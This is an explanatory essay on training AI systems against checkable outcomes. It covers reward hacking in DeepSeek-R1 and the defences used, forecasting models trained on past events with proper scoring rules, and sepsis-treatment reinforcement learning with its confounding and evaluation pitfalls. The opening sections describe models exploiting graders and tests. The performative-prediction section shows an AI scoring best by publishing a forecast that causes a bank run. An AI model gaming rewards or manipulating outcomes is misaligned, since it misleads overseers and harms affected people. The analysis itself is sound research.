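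The share rule gives a rough estimate of how fast reward hacking spreads. Suppose a model tries to solve the task honestly 99% of the time and uses a trick 1% of the time, and the trick always passes. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, the odds in favour of the trick grow by a factor of 1 / 0.9 each round, and the trick becomes as common as honest work after about 44 rounds. If honest attempts pass only 30% of the time, the trick overtakes them in four rounds. Reward hacking should therefore be worst on the problems that are hardest for the model, which are also where a developer has most to gain from training.

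Guo and colleagues observed a case of reward hacking while making DeepSeek-R1. When they trained the language model against a reward model that scored helpfulness, rather than against an automatic check, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, fell. The language model had found answers that the reward model scored highly but that were no better.

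DeepSeek's main defence against reward hacking was to use no reward model for mathematics, programming or logic, because it had found that such models are easy to exploit in long training runs. It had to use one in the last round, but did so for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. It also tried to make the reward model less biased. To build the model's training data, DeepSeek had an AI judge compare each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled, kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of winners and losers so that the model would not learn to favour long answers.

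For the programming problems, DeepSeek's team had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generated large and awkward test inputs. The team threw out any test that a known correct solution failed, then kept only the tests that known incorrect solutions failed. This addresses both faults that OpenAI's auditors describe. The method works for competition problems because thousands of people have already submitted right and wrong solutions to them, which is seldom true of a task in a company's own software.

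Developers also hide the tests from the model so that it can't copy out the expected results. But a model can exploit a test without seeing it. If it produces many different programs and some happen to pass without being correct, training will reinforce those programs. The tests that caught last year's wrong solutions may miss a kind of wrong solution that no human competitor would have thought to submit.

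### From checked answers to advice

When people ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or a lease, their questions don't have a numerical answer that can be checked. If training on checkable answers also made a model better at these questions, some of the grounds for trusting a correct proof might extend to the model's advice.

There is a reasonable case for expecting this. Checking one's work, noticing contradictions and trying another approach are useful in any subject. Much advice also has parts that a program could check. For example, whether somebody can afford a mortgage is partly arithmetic, so a model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes will give better mortgage advice.

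DeepSeek tested its model at several stages, which allows a rough comparison. The first two columns of figures show results before and after a long round of training that relied mostly on checking answers. The last two show results before and after the final round, which combined checks with reward models.

| Test | Before the checks | After the checks | Before the final round | After the final round |
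|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Programming contests (percentile) | 84.5 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU-Pro) | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| Preference test (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Preference test (ArenaHard) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The broad exam, which covers many subjects besides mathematics, is the best evidence that the skill carries over. The score rose by almost ten points. However, the training had included multiple-choice questions on science, of which about 1,600 (7%) were on other topics such as health and medicine. Guo and colleagues also attribute the finished model's lead over an earlier DeepSeek model on exams of this kind mainly to scientific and technical questions. A gain in chemistry after training on chemistry is not very surprising, and it is little evidence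 that the skill carries over to a subject like law.

The two preference tests are closer to what people use chatbots for, and training on checks barely changed their scores. One rose by less than six points and the other fell by about four. Both rose sharply in the final round, when DeepSeek added the reward model for helpfulness. That round also included checks and general instructions, so we can't completely separate their effects from the table, but the earlier and much longer training on checks had produced no comparable gain. On this evidence, how R1 answers open questions comes largely from the kind of approval discussed in the previous section, with an AI judge in place of the raters.

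Still, these results don't prove that the advice failed to improve. Both tests measured which answers a version of GPT-4 preferred, so the scores might not have changed if training on checkable answers had made the advice sounder but no more attractive. The scores might also have risen in the final round without any improvement in the advice, because DeepSeek had built its helpfulness reward by having another model compare answers in ArenaHard's format. A high ArenaHard score after that training is therefore little independent evidence of better advice, much like the user ratings that reassured OpenAI about GPT-4o.

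Developers can use this method for medicine to some extent, because medical exams have answer keys. Like the rubrics that physicians write, the keys reflect what was learned from earlier patients, but matching a key doesn't establish that a patient who follows the answer will recover. Exam writers also pick out the relevant facts in advance, which a worried person asking a medical question has not done.

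Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that researchers began trying to extend R1's method beyond mathematics and programming soon after its release. One way is to have a language model check answers. DeepSeek did this when it collected the 600,000 answers. Where no simple rule could decide whether an answer was right, it gave another model the question, a reference answer and the new answer, and asked whether the two answers agreed. This can handle answers written in ordinary sentences, but it brings back a judge that a persuasive answer might fool.

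Guo and colleagues were cautious about extending reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers are hard to check. They name writing as a task where it is difficult to build a reliable reward. When they had no reliable signal, they used examples prepared by people and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. A grader can only compare an answer with a reference that somebody has already written, and no such reference exists for questions like whether a particular person should leave their job.

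## Forecasting models trained on events that have since happened

Events eventually settle questions about the future, so a developer can reward a model for forecasting what happened without needing an answer key. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a particularly clear case, in which a forecast's reward depends only on whether the event occurred.

### Replaying the past

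The team started with a large collection of dated English-language news and chose a cut-off date. An automated system used only news from before that date to write a yes-or-no question about an event whose outcome would be known later. The model being trained, Qwen3-32B, read news from before the cut-off, reasoned in writing and gave a probability that the event would happen. A second language model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which did not see the forecast, then read later news and decided whether the event had happened.

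*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking, on 31 December 2023, whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight before June 2024. SpaceX did so on 14 March 2024. To ask a model the same question now, a developer shows it only news published by the end of December 2023.

Replaying past events avoids the wait for outcomes. The team's cut-off dates ran from July 2024 to January 2025, and every event was over before training began, so the program could score each forecast immediately. The events also happened after Qwen's pretraining text ended, so the model could not have learned the outcomes from that text.

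For each of 5,120 questions, the model made four forecasts, and the program reinforced the better-scoring ones, much as DeepSeek's did.

### Why exaggeration costs

The reward is the log score:

$$\text{reward} = y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the forecast, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the logarithm of whatever probability the forecast gave to the actual result. It is always negative, and closer to zero is better. If the true chance of an event is 60%, different forecasts score as follows:

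| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.70 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.85 |

For any true chance *q*, the honest forecast has the best average score. At a forecast of *p*, the slope of the average score is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to score better by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the log score and a version of the Brier score as examples.

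The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If the event's true chance is *q*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for misjudging the chance. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% averages 0.24 and a forecast of 90% averages 0.33.

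These are averages, and the score from a single event can favour a worse forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of rolling a die. The right forecast for a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, that training step favours a forecast of 100%. In the table above, the 90% forecast beats the honest one six times out of ten. After about 20 such events, the honest forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead on total score. Against a forecaster who answers 70%, reaching that 95% chance takes about 250 events.

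DeepSeek's training method can undo the protection because it divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose a group contains two forecasts, 60% and 90%, for the event with a 60% chance. The division gives the better-scoring forecast +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between their scores. The 90% forecast scores better six times out of ten, so training favours it even though it is exaggerated. Without the division, the 90% forecast's larger losses when the event doesn't happen would count in full, and training would favour the 60% forecast.

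*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained with the division put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. A model trained without it put 7.9% of its forecasts in those ranges. *Future-as-Label* leaves the division out.

### How much the forecasts improved

Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 500 generated questions from after the training period and on 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, there is no gap if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

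| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 |

The improvement is large, and the Metaculus result matters most because the company's system did not write those questions. But the starting point was very low. The untrained model barely beat a constant answer of 50% on the Brier score and did worse than one on the log score (−0.72 against −0.69). A badly overconfident model can improve its scores a good deal by making less extreme predictions, without learning anything more about the world. The fall in calibration error suggests that this accounts for a fair part of the gain.

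All the authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose system for generating such questions is proprietary, according to the 2025 paper. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that this kind of data works. They have released the dataset and the trained model, so others can check the result.

In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, people betting money still forecast more accurately than a smaller model did after training. On 1,265 questions from Polymarket, a betting site whose prices serve as probabilities, training and averaging seven forecasts together lowered the model's Brier score, a measure of forecast error, from 0.215 to 0.190. The market's prices scored 0.151.

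### Models that look for their own evidence

In these studies, the model read the news the researchers supplied. Two papers from October 2026 extend the training to models that search for evidence themselves.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events. For most events, they asked for forecasts at several dates before the outcome was settled, so that one outcome could score several forecasts. This gave 3,965 tasks. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because many questions had more than two options and the score adds up the error on each. Giving every option equal probability scored 0.771.

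The team then tested searching and forecasting separately by giving the same articles to different models. Articles found by the trained model improved the score of every model that read them, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model outscored the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read identical articles, and by 0.035 when neither had any articles. So training somewhat improved the model's searching, and considerably more its ability to turn the information it had into a probability.

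Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions. After training, its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The researchers interpret the drop in searches as discipline, since the trained model wasted fewer searches after getting empty results.

In a replay, filters must block any page that might reveal the outcome, so many searches return nothing. A model trained this way could learn that searching rarely helps, which is true of the replay but much less true of the live web. Ye and colleagues also tested a forecasting model trained on evidence that researchers had collected in advance. It used fewer tools than the untrained model and had a worse Brier score on their main test.

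Afifi and colleagues report that their model narrowly beat every leading model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 for the next best (lower is better). Without the market price, none of these models did better than a constant answer of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard by design, because the team kept only those where the market price was between 10% and 90%, but the market still scored 0.189 on them.

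### Right for the wrong reasons

Afifi and colleagues reproduce their trained model's reasoning on whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The cut-off was 11 June 2026, well into his second term, but the model searched for his 2024 campaign positions and its reasoning covered what he might do if elected. It gave a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast got an excellent Brier score of 0.04, which would have earned a reward of 0.96 out of 1 in training.

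In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 forecasts on 30 live questions by hand for errors such as overstated evidence and illogical steps. Forecasts with such errors predicted the right outcome about as often as forecasts without them. The comparison is rough because it covers only 30 questions, but it suggests that selecting forecasts by outcome does little to remove bad reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding single outcomes can encourage reasoning that rationalises the result.

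Chai and colleagues responded by removing the outcome from the reward. A language model scores the search and the reasoning against a rubric, without being shown what happened. On 126 Polymarket questions, their best model reached a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.221 for the untrained model and 0.134 for human forecasters. Most of that gain came before the rubric training, when imitating examples and a better way of managing notes improved the score to 0.162. A second version of the rubric training ended at 0.160. The rubric may well help, but it makes the reward depend on a judge's approval again instead of on events, which were too slow and noisy.

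### Which questions can be replayed

Training on past events works only if the events are recent enough. If an event happened before the end of the pretraining text, the model may have memorized the outcome, and rewarding it for recalling that outcome doesn't teach it to forecast. Lee and colleagues call this the knowledge cut-off problem. The problem almost entirely rules out training on consequences with long delays. To train a model on consequences that take ten years, a developer would need a model whose pretraining text stops ten years ago, or would have to wait. Lee and colleagues suggest using past events that models recall poorly, such as which of two similar products sold better, though they say nobody has shown that this improves forecasting in general.

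Some developers wait for real outcomes before training. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that has a model forecast future events, stores the forecasts until the results are known, and then trains the model on them. Forecasts improved over successive days of training. This method is practical when results arrive within days, but not for slow outcomes such as those of a career change.

The question must also have a clear, published answer. *Future-as-Label* uses events, mostly in fields such as politics and business, whose outcomes appeared in news reports within days or weeks. The team discarded any question that Gemini could not resolve with high confidence. Lee and colleagues give "Did ChatGPT released in 2023 have a positive impact on English education?" as an example of a question without a clear resolution. Most questions people ask advisers also lack a clear resolution, or concern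 private lives that no newspaper covers.

Using Gemini to decide whether events happened is a smaller worry. It isn't shown the forecasts, so a persuasive one can't influence its judgment as it might influence a rater's. But it can misread the news. If it got 5% of events wrong at random, it would record events with a 99% chance of happening as having happened only 94% of the time, and 94% would become the best-scoring forecast. A consistent bias would be worse, since the forecasting model would learn to predict Gemini's mistakes. The gains on Metaculus are some evidence that such errors did not dominate.

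### Predicting an event and advising someone

In a replay, the model's forecast cannot affect the event because it has already happened. Proper scoring rules depend on the forecaster having no influence on the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which states it explicitly.

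Oesterheld and colleagues show what can go wrong without it. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If *p* is the published probability, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true, in the sense that publishing them produces exactly that chance of a run. Their log scores are very different:

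| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

The AI gets the best score by publishing a forecast of about 97%, which makes the run almost certain, even though publishing 10% would have left the bank fairly safe. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise shows that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs other rules that avoid this in his model.

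There is a good reason to keep forecasts from influencing the events they predict, but training then never shows what happens when somebody acts on the model's answer. A forecasting model learns what will happen given how people already behave, while an adviser needs to know what would happen under each choice a person could make.

A model can forecast outcomes well without learning what effect an action has on them. Suppose that 40% of students with a private tutor fail an exam, compared with 10% of students without one, because most students who hire tutors are struggling. If the model knows only whether a student has a tutor, its best forecasts are 40% and 10%, and a proper score will reward it for giving them. Without help, the tutored students might have failed 60% of the time, which would mean that tutoring helps, or only 30% of the time, which would mean that it harms. The forecasts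 and their scores would be the same in either case, so the model cannot learn which is true from any amount of this training. A parent who relied on the forecasts to decide whether to hire a tutor would conclude that tutors do harm, even if they help.

Forecasts can still sometimes support good advice. Somebody choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage wants to know whether interest rates will rise, and their choice has no effect on the rates. With a good forecast, they can calculate which mortgage is likely to cost less. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) adds that predicting outcomes can be good enough when outcomes and effects are correlated. Marketing campaigns, for example, often have the most effect on customers who already spend a lot, so a company that predicts spending will pick roughly the right people to contact. With tutoring,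 the students with the weakest records may gain the most.

Lee and colleagues propose extending this training to advice by turning it into conditional forecasts. For example, the question of which charity to support becomes a set of questions about what measurable results would follow from giving to each. But events can settle a conditional forecast only if somebody meets the condition, and people who meet it may differ from those who don't, just as tutored students differ from other students. To learn what tutoring does, a model would need results for similar students with and without a tutor, and enough information to tell which students are similar.

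## Sepsis treatment and training on whether patients survived

Researchers have trained programs to choose treatments in intensive care, rewarding them for each patient who lived and penalizing them for each who died. The programs take in a patient's measurements and return a dose, and are not language models. They are among the closest things in AI to selection by survival, and they show that many questions can remain open even when the reward is the outcome people care about.

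Most of this work concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) cites a World Health Organization estimate of 11 million sepsis-related deaths in 2017, almost a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure dangerously, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can damage the organs, and doctors disagree about how much of each treatment to give and when.

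### How the AI Clinician learned

The best-known of these programs is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 80% of the records from 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record, from around the start of sepsis, into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering program then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar readings, which served as the patient's possible states.

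The treatment at each step was one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died, with no intermediate rewards.

From the records, the program counted how often each treatment in each state led to each other state, ignoring any move that occurred fewer than five times. It then gave every treatment *a* in every state *s* a value:

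$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s') + \gamma V(s')]$$

Here *T* is the estimated probability of moving to state *s′*, *R* is any reward on arrival, and *V* is the value of the best treatment in the new state. The discount γ was 0.99, so later rewards count slightly less. Suppose every patient in some state either recovered or died in the next step, with 80% recovering after one treatment and 90% after another. The treatments' values are 60 and 80, so the program picks the second. It uses the value of 80 to calculate the values of treatments in earlier states, and repeats the calculation until its choices stop changing. The result is a policy, which lists the best treatment for each state.

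The team tested the policy on 79,073 stays from 128 other hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because the 90-day figure was missing. They estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The university's announcement was titled *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

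A rough conversion from Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, helps to show what these values mean:

$$\text{value} \approx \gamma^{T}(100 - 200m)$$

In this formula *m* is the share of patients who die and *T* is the average number of steps before the reward. In the test hospitals 16.4% of patients died. With *T* = 14, the doctors' value should be about 58, close to the reported 56.9. The policy's 84.5 would then mean that only about 1.4% of patients die, or about 8% if we ignore the discount. Komorowski and colleagues hoped for much less, noting that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis deaths, and that even a small reduction would save tens of thousands of lives a year. The size of the estimated improvement is a reason to look closely at how they calculated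 it.

### Why the sickest patients mislead the program

The patients in the records lived or died under treatment that their doctors, not the program, had chosen. So although the reward was survival, the program chose between treatments by calculating how patients would have fared under them.

The calculation can go wrong because of confounding, which occurs when something affects both the treatment people receive and what happens to them. It is the same problem as with the tutored students in the previous section. Take 2,000 hypothetical patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill:

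| Patients | Deaths on a low dose | Deaths on a high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 90 of 900 (10%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Severely ill | 50 of 100 (50%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| All | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 368 of 1,000 (37%) |

The high dose cuts the risk of death by a fifth in both groups, but it looks more than twice as deadly overall because doctors gave it mainly to the severely ill. A program that ignored severity would recommend the low dose for everyone. Following that recommendation would raise deaths from 508 to 600, while giving everyone the high dose would lower them to 480. Every death in the table is correctly recorded, so a more accurate count would not help.

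The AI Clinician accounted for severity by comparing treatments only among patients in the same state. This removes confounding to the extent that the 750 states capture whatever the doctors were responding to. But doctors may also respond to things the records leave out, such as how a patient looks or something a nurse mentioned. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can show that the data include every confounder.

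Similar programs have made the mistake shown in the table. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment, because patients who receive more treatment die more often. Gottesman and colleagues saw policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so minimal treatment, which doctors almost never tried, looked better. Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by excluding treatments that doctors rarely chose.

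The recommended treatments also depend on how the records are sorted into states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same records into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on just 26% of treatments. Picking at random among the 25 options would give 4% agreement, but 26% is still a poor basis for claiming to have found the best treatment.

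### How few patients followed the policy

To judge a policy without using it on anyone, researchers look for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. A common method, importance sampling, weights each patient by

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the probability that doctors would give the treatment the patient received at step *t*, and $\pi_e$ is the probability that the policy would. If the policy always recommends a single treatment, $\pi_e$ is 1 for that treatment and 0 for any other. One disagreement therefore reduces the patient's weight to zero.

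Suppose the policy and the doctor agree half the time at each of 18 steps, independently. The chance of agreeing every time is 1 in 2¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144. Among 10,000 patients we would expect 0.04 complete matches, so it would take about 26 such databases to find one. The result depends heavily on the rate of agreement:

| Agreement at each step | Complete matches among 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
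| 50% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 16 |
| 80% | 180 |
| 90% | 1,501 |

Records provide a good deal of evidence about a policy that closely resembles what doctors already do, but very little about one that often departs from it. The AI Clinician often departed from it, as doctors' vasopressor doses were close to its recommendations 58% of the time and their fluid doses 36%.

Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy for the test, so that it took the recommended treatment 99% of the time and some other treatment 1% of the time. Every patient then has some weight in the estimate, though often very little. Suppose the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 options, and doctors were as likely to choose the recommended treatment as the one they gave. A patient whose treatment differed from the recommendation once then counts about 1/2,400 as much as a patient whose treatment always matched it. The estimate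 still depends mainly on the few patients whose treatment came closest to the policy.

Complete matches are more common than the table implies, because agreement at one step is not independent of agreement at the others. The treatment of a stable patient who needs no drugs, for example, may match a policy for the whole stay. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy they had learned from much the same Boston records and found that, on average, about 25 of 3,855 test patients had received treatment that matched it throughout. Those patients' stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often do had only 167 complete matches.

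Patients whose treatment matches a policy are therefore unusual, and this can make a bad policy look good. By one of the team's measures, the best policy was never to give fluids or vasopressors. The only patients whose treatment matched it were those whose doctors had judged that they needed neither, and such patients rarely die.

The other evidence for the AI Clinician was that deaths were rarest when doctors' doses matched its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues graphed the same comparison for their own policy, and deaths again rose as the doses moved apart. The curves looked very similar for a policy that picked treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody. Most recommended doses are small compared with the largest doses doctors give, so the patients whose doses differed most from the recommendation were mainly those given very large doses, who were the sickest. Gottesman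 and colleagues did not test the AI Clinician itself, but they published this warning five months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, and the two papers shared three authors.

Researchers can run a treatment policy in a simulator and see what happens, which they can't do with existing records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Oberst and Sontag did this with a simplified model of sepsis. Estimates from simulated records were optimistic about the learned policy, but it performed poorly when the researchers used it to treat simulated patients.

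### The authors' reply to their critics

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised several of these problems in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built their own version of the system from the records of 5,366 patients and found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors did. They also asked whether a system that aims only at long-term survival would let blood pressure fall too low.

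Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only patients who received both fluids and vasopressors, which leaves out the decision of whether to start a drug at all. This is a fair objection to treating Jeter and colleagues' analysis as a failed replication.

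They agreed that giving no drugs scores well only because the method discards everyone except the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same bias because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. This rules out a simple preference for doing nothing, but not errors from relying on a small number of unusual patients, which could favour any kind of policy.

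The reply also stressed that the system recommends only treatments that doctors had actually used. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. A rate of 5% is enough to learn something about a single step, but far too low to find patients who followed the policy for many steps in a row.

Komorowski and colleagues had also used their model to simulate patients under the doctors' treatment. It predicted that 22.47% would die, and 22.5% actually died. This is good evidence that the model describes outcomes under the doctors' treatment, but the policy's value depends on what would happen when treatment differs from theirs.

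In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues admitted that the graph of deaths and doses used each patient's average difference from the recommended dose, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as having followed the policy exactly. They also said that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use on patients and that only prospective testing could change that. Their critics were right about the evidence, but the team had not proposed that hospitals start using the AI Clinician.

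### Measurements taken after the dose

Dividing the records into blocks of time can also put cause and effect in the wrong order. Komorowski and colleagues averaged measurements such as heart rate over each four-hour step, and also recorded the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose over four-hour periods. An average over the same four hours as a dose includes readings taken after the doctor gave it.

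Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 for two hours. The doctor then gives a large dose of vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 for the next two hours. The average over the four hours is 65, the usual target in sepsis. If a program treats this average as what the doctor knew when choosing the dose, it will learn that doctors give large doses to patients whose pressure is already on target. At the bedside, where it would have only past readings, it might then recommend a large dose for a patient whose pressure had been a steady 65 and who needed no vasopressor.

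The shift can also hide the benefit of a treatment. A drug that works within an hour makes the patient look healthier in the same time step the doctor gave it. The program then compares this patient with others who were never as ill, so the recovery appears to be due to a mild illness. To avoid both errors, a developer has to pair each dose only with measurements taken before it. Laboratory results need the same care, since the AI Clinician received some of them timed to when a nurse or doctor took the sample, before the treating doctor could have seen the result.

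The shift does more harm when a treatment acts quickly compared with the length of a step, and four hours is long for a drug that can change blood pressure in minutes. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) compared several step lengths and found that policies learned with steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. They also judged those policies from records, so their comparison has the same weaknesses as other evaluations done that way.

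Testing on past records may miss such faults, since researchers usually cut the test records the same way as the training records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) shows a related fault in simulations that did not involve sepsis. Programs trained on evenly spaced decisions adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular times, and the standard checks on past data could not detect this problem. According to the study, a falsely good result could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too soon.

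### Rewards that arrive before the patient leaves hospital

A reward that depends only on survival gives a program one piece of information for a patient's whole stay, which makes it hard to tell which of 18 decisions helped. Developers therefore often add rewards for earlier signs of improvement, such as higher blood pressure.

Komorowski and colleagues deliberately avoided this. Their reply cites trials suggesting that treatments that improve proxies such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. They add that experienced doctors often have to remind junior colleagues that making the numbers look good may not be the best treatment.

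Survival is also a crude measure. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, point out that it treats all survivors alike, whether they go home well or leave with severe complications. They had a language model read doctors' discharge summaries and score each patient's course from 1 to 5. They trained a reward model on pairs of patients with different scores, using the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for chatbot ratings. The resulting policy was associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, with mortality results comparable to those of policies trained on outcomes. A richer reward may well be an improvement, but it makes training depend on a judge's opinion, which had seemed unnecessary in this field.

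### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study addresses a much narrower question. Doctors treating septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide when to add vasopressin. The study, known as OVISS, used records of 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals.

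The program learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Each hour, it chose whether to start vasopressin. The reward depended partly on whether the patient died in hospital and partly on blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, a score for organ failure, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock.

The main test used 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. The rule would also have started the drug somewhat earlier, and while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. In hours when the doctor's action matched the rule, the odds of death were lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

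Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. About 41% of the test patients died, so the odds of death were 0.68. If following the rule really multiplied those odds by 0.81, about 36% would die, or five fewer in every hundred, which would be an important improvement in care.

But doctors chose when to follow the rule, so this is an association. Patients whose care matched the rule may have been less ill in ways that the records miss. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors removed it, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that a team that starts vasopressin early may be watching the patient more closely, in which case the patient might survive mostly because of that attention rather than the vasopressin.

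The team calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be, using a figure called the E-value:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

Death was a common outcome in this study, so a usual approximation for *RR*, the ratio of risks, is 1/√0.81, or 1.11. This makes *E* 1.46. To explain the whole result, a hidden variable would have to change both the chance of matching care and the chance of death by a factor of at least about 1.46, beyond what the recorded variables already account for. By the same formula, a factor of only 1.27 would move the edge of the confidence interval to "no effect". Close attention from a good team could plausibly have an effect of that size.

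Some of the other checks were reassuring. For example, matching the rule did not predict whether patients died in odd or even blocks of time, which no treatment should affect. However, the odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so this test could not rule out a bias as large as the main result. The main association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. A real benefit might weaken under such changes, but a doctor deciding whether to start a drug would want a result that holds despite them.

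OVISS is still better evidence than the AI Clinician. A decision about one drug can stay much closer to existing practice than a choice among 25 options every four hours, and the team tested the rule in several sets of hospitals. But among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it at some point, doctors started it in the recommended hour for only 14%.

### What random assignment adds

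Neither the AI Clinician paper nor OVISS includes a trial that treated patients according to the learned policy, and both call for one. Eight years after the AI Clinician, Tan and colleagues again used records both to learn their policies and to evaluate them.

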